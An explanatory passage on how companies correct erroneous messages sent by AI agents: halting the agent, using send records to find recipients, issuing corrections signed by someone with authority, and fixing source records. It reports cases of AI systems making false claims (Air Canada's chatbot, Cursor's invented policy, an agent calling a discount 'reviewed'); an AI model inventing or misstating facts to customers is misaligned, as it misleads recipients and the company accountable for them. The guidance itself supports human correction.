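### Correcting a message after release

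When a company discovers that an agent has sent a wrong message, it first has to stop the agent from sending more like it. It then needs to find the recipients, tell them what was wrong and correct the record that led to the error.

Someone with authority over the subject should send the correction. A customer who has received two conflicting messages from the same company needs to know which one to believe, and another unsigned email from the agent would not settle that. For the discount, the account manager could write that the earlier email was mistaken and that the committee has not considered the request, and say when it will. The company also has to decide what to do for a customer who has already relied on the promise. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error to Jake Moffatt but still refused the refund.

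To find the people who received an error, a company needs records made at the time of sending. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 letters contained a wrong price. A company that kept a copy of each letter can write to those 100 customers, but one that kept only the template may have to write to all 10,000, including the 9,900 the mistake never affected. The records FINRA requires, which include a copy of the communication and its dates of use, are a reasonable minimum for any agent that writes to the public. An agent's log should also cover calendar entries, shared files and portal pages.

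Recipients forward messages, so the company has no record of some copies. A correction can ask recipients to pass it on, and it should appear wherever the error spread. Cursor's co-founder posted his correction on Reddit, where customers were discussing the invented policy. If the original message disclosed private information, the correction should not repeat it, and the company also has to tell the people whose information it was. Speed matters more if the recipient also uses an agent, because that agent could accept an offer or make a payment within seconds. The Financial Conduct Authority has told firms to prepare to deal with customers' AI agents.

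Staff have to correct the source record and every other document that repeated the error, as well as the email. Otherwise, in the discount case, the next agent to open the customer record would still find the word "reviewed" and could repeat the false claim. The deal summary would still omit that the finance manager's support was tentative, and the sales forecast might still count on the renewal at the lower price. Staff also have to date the changes so that an agent comparing two versions can tell which is newer. They should note what the customer was told and when, because a colleague who sees only the corrected record will not understand why the customer believes the discount is settled.
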